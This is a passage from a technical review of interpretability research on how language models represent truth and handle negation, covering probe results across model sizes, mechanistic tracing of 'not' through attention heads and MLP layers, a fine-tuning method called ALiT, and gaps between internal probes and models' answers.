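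Qwen2.5-1.5B fails the test that Bao and colleagues used, although its activations contain good information about whether negated statements are true. However, these measurements come from about halfway through the model's 28 layers, and Vicidomini chose the layer for the probe test using affirmative statements. The axes become perpendicular at about two-fifths of the depth of Llama-3.1-8B and about a third of the depth of LLaMA-2-13B, and they may do so later in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The comparison is loose because the statements differed, but it suggests that a better way to look for a representation threshold is to measure the depth at which the axes become perpendicular in models of many sizes from one family. The threshold would be the size below which they never do.

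For affirmative statements, the effect of size within a model family looks gradual. Vicidomini measured how well a single direction separated true from false statements in CounterFact, a set of facts that includes obscure ones, such as the native languages of minor historical figures. The table compares three Qwen2.5 models. The last column shows the share of 200 facts that each model completed correctly.

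| Parameters | AUROC, single direction | AUROC, full linear probe | Facts completed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 0.76 | 28 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 0.85 | 32 |
| 3 billion | 0.83 | 0.88 | 38 |

Part of the improvement probably comes from larger models storing more facts. A probe cannot separate true from false statements about a person's native language if the model has no information about which language that person grew up speaking. Size could improve results on negated statements in the same way, without any change in how the model handles "not". Tests of a representation threshold should therefore use only facts that every model in the comparison has stored.

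### Size, training compute and post-training

Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the larger Llama-2-13B, but Meta trained the newer model on far more text. The next table applies the compute formula from the first section to Meta's published token counts for each generation.

| Base model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Compute (operations) | Topics, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
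| Llama-2-7B | 7 | 2 | 8.4 × 10²² | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 | 2 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 15 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 15 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 |

The number of topics goes 0, 4, 4, 5 whether we sort the models by parameters or by compute, so compute orders these results no better than size does. The jump from 0 to 4 falls between 7 and 8 billion parameters, which would be a remarkably narrow threshold for size. The same jump spans roughly a doubling of compute, after which a further increase of more than fourfold adds no topics.

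Parameter count alone cannot explain the jump. Bao and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B, which is almost the same size as Llama-2-7B, and its probes worked on four topics, with only marginal success on scientific facts. Mistral has not published the number of training tokens, so this comparison is of little use for judging the effect of compute. Llama-2-70B would be a more useful test. It has as many parameters as Llama-3.1-70B, but its training compute, about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, is close to that of Llama-3.1-8B. If its results at a comparable depth resembled those of Llama-3.1-8B, that would be evidence that compute is the better measure.

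Comparisons across model families make compute look less promising. Alibaba reports training Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which gives the 1.5-billion version up to 1.6 × 10²³ operations, about the same as Llama-2-13B. Yet a probe trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones the wrong way round in the Qwen model. Gemma-2-2B did well with much less compute. Google reports training it on 2 trillion tokens, or roughly 3 × 10²² operations, which is well under half the compute of Llama-2-7B, a model that failed on every topic. However, Google trained the Gemma model by distillation, meaning it learned to imitate a larger model's predictions, and the formula leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. The tests also used different layers and statements, so these comparisons are better at ruling out a simple rule than at establishing another one.

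Post-training can change how a truth probe ranks negated statements while model size stays the same and compute hardly changes. Laubrock found that a probe trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones incorrectly in two base models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, and correctly after supervised fine-tuning. Converted to AUROC, the scores rose from 0.18 to 0.69 in OLMo 2 and from 0.16 to 0.98 in Apertus. Training the base version of OLMo 2 7B on about 4 trillion tokens took slightly more compute than training Llama-2-13B.

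Fine-tuning may achieve this partly by making existing information more prominent. In Vicidomini's measurements of Gemma-2-2B on affirmative statements, the AUROC of a single direction rose from 0.78 in the base model to 0.88 in the post-trained one. The AUROC of a full linear probe, which can combine information from many directions, rose only from 0.875 to 0.883. In Qwen2.5-3B, post-training raised the single direction's AUROC only from 0.83 to 0.84.

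Bao and colleagues describe their trend in terms of general capability, measured by scores on standard benchmarks, rather than size. This fits their results better, since Mistral-7B scores between Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B on those benchmarks. But capability combines the effects of size, training data and post-training, so we can't tell from the correlation which of them matters. Using capability also makes the threshold claim less informative, because the claim would then be that models that do better on tests in general also represent truth more consistently, and it wouldn't predict which models those will be.

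### How a truth direction can form during training

The amount of training can affect how a model of fixed size represents truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) trained very small Transformers on an artificial language. Each example contained two facts, such as a country and its capital followed by a person and their nationality. In some examples both facts were correct, and in the others random words replaced both correct answers. A model that detected an error in the first fact could therefore predict that the second would probably be wrong too.

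Real text has a weaker pattern of this kind. Annotators marked events in a collection of news articles as certainly true or certainly false, and two events in the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false events were distributed at random.

The small models learned in two phases. They memorized the individual facts within a few training steps, and only much later formed a direction that separated true from false statements. The rewards for the two kinds of learning help explain this order. In one experiment there were 512 possible answers and 99% of the examples were correct. Memorizing a fact can save up to about 9 bits of prediction error, because log₂ 512 = 9. Knowing whether an example is correct saves only

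H(0.99) = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

on average. This cannot be the whole explanation, though. In a simpler version with fixed attention, a truth direction formed even when every training example was correct.

The model retrieves the answer it has memorized and compares it with the one it reads by subtracting the second from the first. The two largely cancel when they match, but both remain when they differ, which leaves a larger result. A later step that rescales the activations turns this difference in size into a difference in direction.

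If larger models form truth directions in the same way, a model could store a fact long before it develops a truth direction, and longer training could produce that direction without extra parameters. But the experiment does not distinguish truth from association. Ravfogel and colleagues define the true answer as the one that most often accompanies the subject in training, and their language has no word for "not". A direction that measured only how often two words occur together would pass the same test. The mechanism could therefore explain the polarity-dependent direction as easily as the general one, and a model would need a further step to reverse the result for a negated statement.

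More training doesn't reliably favor truth over plausibility either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models at different points in pre-training. The prompt first gave examples of claims that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The models then judged claims whose plausibility was misleading, including common misconceptions and surprising truths such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury". As training progressed, the models switched back and forth between following what was true and what sounded true. The paper tested the models' answers, not their activations, but it shows why comparing a single checkpoint of each model can be risky.

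### Limits that remain after negation works

If correct results on negated statements marked the point at which a model forms a general representation of truth, the same direction should work on other statements whose truth the model can determine. In some cases it does. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC averaged 0.96 on statements about cities, including negated and combined ones. This is good evidence for a shared truth feature, since sums and statements about cities share very little vocabulary.

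The transfer mostly fails when a statement requires counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on similar statements about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about whether these statements were true, but the two-city probe's direction captured little of it. Accuracy already fell when the lists grew from two cities to three. With two cities, the model may only have to check each one, as it would for a statement joined by "and". Probes trained on one-step sums also did much worse on sums with two or three steps.

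The truth direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities and "Answer:" after them, and the resulting direction was almost perpendicular to the one for the statements alone. A meaningless opening line, "Green table running bright.", also changed the direction, but less. Different questions about correctness produced similar directions. A probe fitted to plain statements may therefore fail when the same model is answering a question about them, even if the probe handles "not" correctly.

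### GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-27B

Tariq, Cong and colleagues report the largest difference between model sizes in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, they found no abstract representation of negation. The model performed close to random on their artificial logic tasks and relied on which words were present, regardless of how they were combined.

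In Gemma-2-27B, a small set of features at layer 10 responded to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-". Changing these features switched whether the model treated a statement as affirmed or denied. The features therefore seem to represent negation itself rather than one particular word. Disabling related features in earlier layers weakened the later representations by about 40%.

The two models differ in size by a factor of more than 200, are five years apart in age, and were trained on very different data. Tariq and colleagues also changed the task between the two stages of the study. The results are equally consistent with a threshold anywhere in that size range and with gradual improvement, though the findings for models with 1.5 and 2 billion parameters suggest that much of the change happens near the lower end.

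The Gemma experiment also used invented words, so that the model could not rely on familiar associations. This is a strong test of whether the model represents negation as an operation. But a statement about invented words has no truth value in the real world, and a model can correctly reverse "The blick is a dax" without any information about blicks. These features are therefore evidence that the model can separate a statement from its denial, which is the first step in the argument for a world model. Separate evidence is needed for the second step, that the model evaluates the statement against a representation of how things are.

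## How language models compute negation

A model that represents "not" must also use that representation to change its answer. Researchers have traced how several open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters do this. These models contain working mechanisms for negation but still get many negated prompts wrong, and researchers disagree about why the mechanisms so often fail to determine the answer.

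### Attention heads, MLP layers and patching

Each layer of a Transformer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, giving some positions more weight than others. The MLP then processes each position separately, using thousands of units called neurons. Both add their output to the activations at that position. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

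Much factual recall fits this additive design. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" can each raise the score of "Italy" independently. As Zhou and colleagues point out, "not" cannot work this way because it does not raise the score of any particular answer on its own. It has an effect only in combination with what it negates.

Researchers use activation patching to find the components that compute negation. They run the model on two prompts, such as a question and its negation, copy one component's output from the first run into the second, and measure how much the answer changes. They can also disable a component, which is called ablation.

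### Sensitive to "not" but often wrong

Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions in four formats, giving 648 prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each prompt has an affirmative version with "indeed" in place of "not". They chose one right answer for each version, such as "dog" for the negated prompt and "frog" for the affirmative one, and compared the logits of the two answers in six base models of roughly 7 billion parameters.

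Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the right answer had the higher logit. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which "not" shifted the logits towards "dog", by any amount. Suppose the logit for "frog" is 4 higher than the logit for "dog" after "indeed", but only 1 higher after "not". "Not" reduces "frog" from 55 times as probable as "dog" to 2.7 times as probable, so the model is sensitive to the negation but still wrong. The last column of the table shows accuracy on negated prompts after an ablation described below.

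| Model | Accuracy, affirmative (%) | Accuracy, negated (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Accuracy, negated, late attention blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Llama-3.1 was not guessing on negated prompts, although its 50.5% accuracy was close to chance. It ranked the affirmative answer first in 95.2% of affirmative prompts, so if "not" had no effect, it would have gotten only 4.8% of the negated ones right. To reach 50.5%, it must have reversed the order of the two answers in at least 45.7% of pairs.

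Sensitivity is a lenient measure, since a tiny shift counts as much as a large one. Some of the shift may also come from "indeed", which could strengthen "frog" in the affirmative version. But the shift is not random, because when Zhou and colleagues picked the two answer words at random, they got an average shift as large as the real one less than 0.2% of the time. Averaging over several possible answers instead of using one raised accuracy on negated prompts to 53–64%, so using a single answer explains part of the error but not most of it.

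### How "not gas" becomes "solid"

Zhou and colleagues then traced the computation in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to test two hypotheses. The suppression hypothesis is that the model raises the scores of all words that fit the general category, then lowers the scores of those that fit the negated phrase. The construction hypothesis is that the model forms a representation of "not gas" that itself favors words such as "solid".

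The computation begins in the first few layers, where attention heads carry information about "not" to the phrase it negates. By layer 4 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier could identify almost perfectly from the activations at "amphibian" whether "not" or "indeed" preceded it. The model may not use this information, so the next step was to interfere with the attention heads that feed the final position, where the answer forms.

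Zhou and colleagues blocked attention in selected layers by letting the last token attend only to itself and the first token, which has no meaningful content. Heads normally give these two positions 64–80% of their attention, so the restriction is fairly mild. Blocking a few neighboring layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Blocking layers around layer 17 improved it, and blocking much later layers made little difference. Patching in outputs from the affirmative prompt also pointed to the middle layers.

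To see what these heads contribute, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the heads' outputs directly into scores for words in the vocabulary. For "not gas" the heads promoted "solid", for "not in Asia" they promoted "America", and for "not located near the ocean" they promoted "inland". Another language model then examined the ten tokens promoted most at each layer from 10 to 18. For more than 80% of prompts, it found a word related to the negated meaning in at least one layer. For just over 30% of prompts, it found words related to the original concept among the tokens whose scores were lowered most, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe". Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both methods but rely more on construction.

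The 80% figure is easy to reach because only one of the 90 tokens for each prompt has to match. "Solid" and "America" also often occur near "gas" and "Asia", so they might be among the promoted tokens even without a negation. Repeating the search on the affirmative prompts would show how many of these words appear because of "not". The better evidence is that matches were most common at layer 14, where blocking attention did the most damage.

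In the last step, later MLP layers promote a specific answer. After "Here is a list of operating systems that are not open source:", a feature at layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". This seems to draw on the fact that Windows is not open source, although the strong association between Windows and operating systems would favor the same answer. This step has the least evidence. Zhou and colleagues inspected about 20 examples by hand and found clearly interpretable features in 8.

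### The late attention shortcut

If the middle layers produce a suitable alternative, something must be overriding it in the prompts that the models get wrong. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to attention heads in later layers, which promote words associated with the negated phrase, such as "frog" after "amphibian". To test this, they blocked attention at the final position from a chosen layer to the end of the network. Starting the block at layer 17 raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. Accuracy on affirmative prompts was close to normal with the same block, so the blocked attention contributed little to it.

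The gains in the table may be slightly too high, because Zhou and colleagues tried every layer and picked the best one using the same prompts they report results on. But all six models improved by at least 7 percentage points. Even then, the models got about a third of negated prompts wrong, so late attention cannot be the only cause of the errors.

The shortcut seems to develop early in training. In the copies of OLMo 2 that its developers released from different points in pre-training, accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply at first, then partly recovered and leveled off. The model was sensitive to "not" early on. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shortcut heads formed while accuracy was falling. The arithmetic of NeQA would also produce this curve if the model learned which animals are amphibians before its response to "not" was strong enough to reverse the answer. In either case,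 accuracy fell and partly recovered while the number of parameters stayed the same.

### Repeated answers in newer models

Yoon and colleagues studied negation in assistants using a benchmark of 105,048 pairs of prompts, which they made by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into existing questions. Of the six sources, PopQA and RippleEdits test factual knowledge, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds require reasoning over supplied information, and GQA and PTR contain questions about images.

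The table shows how often (%) each of six of the eight models changed its answer under negation when it had got the original question right. Llama 3.1 cannot process images, so its average covers four sources.

| Model | PopQA | RippleEdits | PhantomWiki | SynthWorlds | GQA | PTR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.8 | 14.1 | 66.4 | 35.0 | 46.3 | 31.8 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.1 | 31.1 | 50.4 | 42.3 | 58.3 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
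| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 44.8 | 70.1 | 42.9 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 13.5 | 26.8 | 32.2 | – | – | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.3 | 43.6 | 39.1 | 31.6 | 61.4 | 57.1 | 48.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.3 | 51.0 | 67.0 | 34.9 | 73.7 | 68.6 | 60.3 |

The average rises with model size in the Gemma family, but the results on individual sources don't always rise. On PhantomWiki, the 12-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often than the 4-billion one. On SynthWorlds, going from 12 to 27 billion parameters made almost no difference. General ability doesn't predict the ranking well either. GPT-5.6 Luna answered more of the original questions correctly than Gemma 3 27B (52% against 45%) but changed fewer of its answers under negation.

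When models did change their answers, the new answers were nearly always of the right kind, such as another city when the question asked for a city. The tendency to repeat more confident answers was stronger in some models than in others.

### Reasoning, and whether "not" looks like a slip

Yoon and colleagues do not state whether the models that can reason before answering, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did so in this test. This matters because written reasoning greatly improved the larger PaLM models' accuracy on NeQA. Until someone repeats the test with reasoning switched on and off, we can't assume these results are the best the models can do.

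Some repeated answers could also be sensible responses to odd questions. A person who reads "What is not the capital of Spain?" might assume that "not" is a slip and reply "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues' checks don't rule this out. To screen the questions, they told GPT-5.6 Luna to judge whether each was grammatical, "not naturalness or pragmatic plausibility", and three of the researchers applied the same criteria to a sample of 240. The link with confidence also fits this explanation, since the question somebody probably meant to ask is most obvious when its answer is well known.

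Other evidence fits the slip explanation less well. People are unlikely to type "by no means" by accident, so comparing the four forms of negation would be a useful test. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 changed their answers far less often on RippleEdits than on any other source, even though it consists of unfinished statements, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", rather than questions that a helpful assistant might correct. Zhou and colleagues' prompt about an animal that is not an amphibian is ordinary English, though they tested only base models. The slip explanation probably accounts for some of the repetition, and giving the same questions to people would show how much.

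### Suppression and a favored alternative

Yoon and colleagues traced the computation in four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. In that model, information about "not" first reached the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11. It passed from those words to the end of the prompt in layers 22 to 25. Patching the route from those words to the end moved the model's preference about 22% of the way back to the original answer, while patching the direct route from "not" to the end moved it only 1.3%. *How Language Models Compute Negation* describes a similar path in Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models and concludes that the models do not finish computing an answer and then reverse it in late layers.

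Adding "not" to a question changed the activations at the end of the prompt in nearly the same direction whatever the question was, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the mean change. Subtracting this direction restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The direction therefore seems to encode that the question is negated, but not which answer to give instead.

In response to the signal, heads in later layers that retrieve the original answer attend less to "Spain". Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which raises the scores of cities in general. Certain MLP neurons then favor a particular city, such as Paris.

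This favored candidate tends to be the same for every question of a given kind. If it is Paris, the method works for Spain but fails for France. The models' answers show the same weakness. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and source, the models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also their most common reply to negated questions of that kind.

Lowering the original answer's score seems to matter more than raising the alternative's. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the response of 256 selected neurons to "not", the original answer's log-probability fell by 8.3. The alternative's also fell, by 1.1, so it became more likely relative to the original only because it fell less.

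The same changes occurred more weakly when the model repeated its answer. One head in Gemma 3 12B reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% when the answer changed, but only from 38% to 17% when it didn't. In cases where the model repeated its answer, Yoon and colleagues doubled the selected neurons' response to "not" and removed what certain heads retrieved from words like "Spain". This changed the answer in 33 to 46% of cases, depending on the model. The mechanism was therefore active in many failures but too weak to change the answer, though the intervention left most repeated answers unchanged.

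The account fits Gemma 3 best. Subtracting the negation direction at layer 24 had no clear effect in Llama 3.1 and a small one in Qwen3.5, although subtracting it at an earlier layer worked better in both. The account also doesn't explain why confidence is associated with repetition. Yoon and colleagues found no evidence in any of the four models for the obvious explanation, that the heads retrieve the original answer more strongly in the cases that fail.

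### Training a stronger correction

If the response to "not" points the right way but is too weak, training should be able to strengthen it. Yoon and colleagues designed a method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT) to do this. It first computes a target for the model to match:

target logits = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits).

With β = 1, the target is what the model already produces for the negated question. A larger β amplifies the change that "not" causes. The method uses the smallest β, up to 20, for which an alternative beats the original answer by as much as the original answer used to lead.

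For example, suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 4 on the original question, and "Madrid" still leads by 7 to 6 on the negated one. The change is −3 for "Madrid" and +2 for "Paris". The original lead was 6, so the method needs

(4 + 2β) − (10 − 3β) = 6,

which gives β = 2.4 and target scores of 2.8 for "Madrid" and 8.8 for "Paris". A more confident original answer requires a larger correction. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's answers to ordinary questions close to what they were.

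Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on about 15,000 pairs from PopQA. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on new PopQA questions, and from 47% to 85% on the other five sources. The average score on four general benchmarks fell slightly, from 78.0 to 77.7. Gemma 3 27B without this training reached only 68% on PopQA, so a small amount of targeted training helped far more there than using a model with about twice as many parameters.

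The answer-change rate can be misleading, as the comparison methods show. Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers also reached 97% on PopQA, but mostly by teaching the model to repeat a few stock replies. When the original answer was the model's usual reply to negated questions, the rate fell from 34% to 19%. Two other methods, which trained the model to avoid or disfavor the original answer, raised the rate to 100%, but about half of the new answers were of the wrong kind. ALiT largely avoided both problems. Because its targets only extend a change the model already makes, its success is also good evidence that the untrained model's response to "not" is usually in the right direction.

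### How far the two accounts disagree

Zhou and colleagues describe a correct mechanism that competes with a separate shortcut. Yoon and colleagues find the weakness in the mechanism itself, which makes one answer less likely and a default candidate more likely, even if the negation rules that candidate out. They contrast this with theories of human reading, such as Fischler and colleagues' two-step model, in which the sentence's meaning before negation helps determine what the negation excludes.

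The prompts may explain part of the difference. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the model must name an animal outside that category, so a representation of "not an amphibian" is useful. The question "What is not the capital of Spain?" can be answered with any city except Madrid, so a default answer is usually enough. The models also differ. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model in which both groups traced the mechanism, but Zhou and colleagues used the base version and Yoon and colleagues used the post-trained one.

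It could also be hard to tell whether a model is constructing the meaning of a negated phrase or promoting a favored alternative. When attention heads promote "America" for "not in Asia", they may be representing what lies outside Asia, or "America" may be their default continent. Checking what the same heads promote for "not in America" would help to separate these explanations. If they still promoted "America" most strongly, it would be a default.

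The two explanations of failure also overlap. The late heads that promote "frog" after "amphibian" and the heads that retrieve "Madrid" from "Spain" seem to have much the same function, and in both accounts the answer is wrong when their contribution outweighs the correction. The accounts differ on how much of the failure to attribute to these heads. Blocking all late attention removed about a third of Llama-3.1-8B's errors in Zhou and colleagues' test. In Yoon and colleagues' test, removing what five selected heads retrieved changed only 5% of Gemma 3 12B's repeated answers.

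Mann and colleagues found a related conflict when they told models not to mention something. Early layers suppressed the forbidden word, but a few attention heads in the middle layers amplified it. Competition between components therefore also occurs outside questions about facts, even if its location varies.

### GPT-2 Small

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, applied similar methods to GPT-2 Small, the model in which Tariq and colleagues found no abstract representation of negation. They wrote 12,000 sentence pairs and measured how negation changed the probability of a target word t:

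score = log P(t | affirmative) − log P(t | negated).

They treat a positive score as a failure and report failure rates of 100% for sentences about capitals, 60% for abilities and 25% for driving vehicles. But if the target after "Paris is not the capital of" is "France", a positive score means that "not" made "France" less likely, as it should. The average score for capitals was 2.04, which corresponds to a target word about eight times less likely after the negation. The 100% failure rate therefore looks more like evidence that GPT-2 Small responds to "not" in the right direction.

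Patching pointed to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of the model's 12. Disabling them while the model read negated sentences about abilities raised the score, meaning the target word became even less likely after the negation. These heads may therefore weaken the effect of negation, like the shortcut heads in larger models. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that these heads carry a signal favoring the affirmative answer.

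Other results conflict with this explanation. Inserting the heads' activations from the affirmative sentence raised the score further, although it should have made the two sentences more alike. On 360 pairs from another dataset, disabling the heads changed the score slightly in the opposite direction, from 0.762 to 0.755. The study shows that some middle-layer heads affect what GPT-2 Small predicts after "not", but it doesn't show whether the model has a negation mechanism that a stronger mechanism overrides.

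### Working negation in models that answer wrongly

Models that do badly on negated questions can still handle "not" very well when translating. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied six models, including four that Yoon and colleagues also tested. All six almost always kept the negation when translating between English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese.

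To find out how, Nguyen and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between negated and affirmative sentences. They added or subtracted this average difference in the model's activations during translation. Adding it should turn "We will finish the chapter tonight" into a translation that says we won't. The first two columns of the table show how often this worked for English sentences, counting only translations that otherwise kept the original meaning. The last column repeats Yoon and colleagues' average, with their figure for Qwen3.5 added.

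| Model | Negation added (%) | Negation removed (%) | Answers changed under negation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 86.9 | 77.0 | not tested |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.0 | 88.0 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.0 | 95.0 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.9 | 91.0 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98.0 | 93.0 | 52.9 |

Random directions almost never had this effect. The direction from English sentences also worked on the other three languages, so it represents more than the English word "not". In the three models with suitable sparse autoencoders, a single feature was enough to add or remove negation in most sentences.

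Translation is easier in that the model only has to carry the denial into another language, and no well-known answer like "Madrid" competes with it. Like the features that Tariq and colleagues found in Gemma-2-27B, the direction therefore supports the first step of the argument for a world model but not the second.

The results do count against the third step, which requires correct answers to appear at about the same time as the representation of negation. A model with 1 billion parameters already has a direction that controls negation, while models many times larger still give the same answer to a large share of questions after they are negated. Accuracy on negated questions depends on the size of the correction for negation relative to the support for the original answer, and both can change gradually. A jump in accuracy could therefore occur when the correction from an existing mechanism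 becomes larger than that support. To distinguish this from the appearance of a new mechanism, researchers would need to measure the correction and the support separately in models of many sizes, including some too small to answer any negated question correctly.

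## Truth that is represented but not used in the answer

Post-training can correct a model that ranks negated statements backwards, without adding parameters. Laubrock found this in Apertus 1.5 8B, an open Swiss model. Before post-training, the model's answers tended to favor false negated statements over true ones, yet a probe could tell the two apart perfectly. Laubrock concludes that post-training changes the readout, the step by which represented information becomes an answer. The model's answers clearly improved, but whether the base model already represented the truth of these statements is less certain than the probe scores suggest.

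### Earlier gaps between answers and internals

Studies of other tasks had already found that answers can understate what a model has computed. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, measured the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and also prompted the model to say which was more likely to come next. The direct measurement generally did as well as prompting or better, so a wrong answer to a prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks an ability.

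Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared answers with probes in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On a set of true and false claims written by crowdworkers, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time and a linear probe was right 71.0% of the time. On yes-or-no questions from web searches, the gap was less than one percentage point. Confident contradictions between probe and answer were common only on the crowdworkers' claims. The probes often did better because their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. They also had the advantage of training on many labelled examples, which the models were not given. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on such examples, its answers beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

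### Six model families on negated statements

Laubrock tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, on 748 pairs of negated statements from Marks and Tegmark. In one pair, "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true and "The city of Bokaro is not in India" is false. The statements and prompts were in English, but the study's main experiments, on whether a person or an AI had written a text, used German. Laubrock asked each model whether a statement was true or false and computed the score as log P("True") − log P("False"), averaged over both orders of the answer options.

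The measure of success is d′ (d-prime), which psychologists use to describe how well a judge separates two classes. Laubrock computes it from AUROC:

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC),

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 is chance, 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and negative values mean that false statements tend to score higher than true ones. A perfect AUROC would make d′ infinite, so Laubrock caps it at a value that depends on the number of statements, here 4.54.

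Probes trained and tested on negated statements reached 4.54 in all six base models and at least 4.31 in the post-trained ones. The models' answers varied far more. In the table, "fine-tuned" refers to models after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. Only three of the families have a published version from that stage.

| Model | Base, d′ | Base, AUROC | Fine-tuned, d′ | Final, d′ |
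|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 0.27 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 1.00 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 1.00 | – | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.52 | – | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 0.92 | – | 4.54 |

The Gemma base models' scores warrant caution because the models gave "True" and "False" combined only 18% and 25% of their probability. The scores therefore describe a preference between two words the models would rarely have produced. The decline in OLMo 3 is smaller than it looks, since d′ stretches differences near the top of the scale. A fall in d′ from 4.54 to 3.80 corresponds to a fall in AUROC from 1.00 to about 0.996.

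Missing knowledge cannot explain the low scores of Apertus and OLMo 2. Both base models scored at least 4.38 on the affirmative versions, so they had stored the facts and could use the words "True" and "False" to report them. On affirmative statements about more obscure facts, OLMo 2's base answers scored 1.79 and the probe scored only 2.15. Post-training helped where the answers fell well short of the probe, but it raised the answers on these obscure facts only to 1.84, seemingly because the model's knowledge was the limit.

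### A misplaced cut-off or a reversed order

Probes sometimes beat a model's answers because the cut-off between those answers is in the wrong place. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether conclusions followed from given premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did not follow, in most cases because their polarity had been reversed. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But the strength of its preference for "YES" over "NO" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for a probe. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy to 81%. Most of the information that seemed hidden was therefore already in the model's output probabilities.

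The base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 also had a misplaced cut-off, since they answered "False" almost every time. About half of the statements are false, so both would score close to 50% on an ordinary accuracy test. Their scores are still very different. If true and false statements have normally distributed scores with equal spread, a cut-off halfway between the two averages gives

accuracy = Φ(d′ / 2),

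where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. Moving the cut-off there would raise OLMo 2 to about 66% but lower Apertus to about 33%. A cut-off shifts the verdict on every statement in the same direction, so it cannot put them in the wrong order.

Villuri and colleagues did see reversed orders in one condition, where models had to reply with arbitrary letters instead of "YES" and "NO". The AUROC of Qwen3-4B's answers then fell as low as 0.03. But confusion about the labels can't explain the result for Apertus, because Apertus used the same two words correctly for affirmative statements. Villuri and colleagues also conclude that post-training neither causes nor fixes the misplaced cut-off. This doesn't conflict with Laubrock's finding, because that finding concerns the order of the scores.

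### What the perfect probes detect

Laubrock overstates how strongly the perfect probes support the claim that every base model had combined the fact with the negation. In this set, a negated statement is true exactly when the city and country do not match. A probe trained only on negated statements could therefore score 4.54 by detecting whether the city and country match and reversing the result, even if the model had ignored "not".

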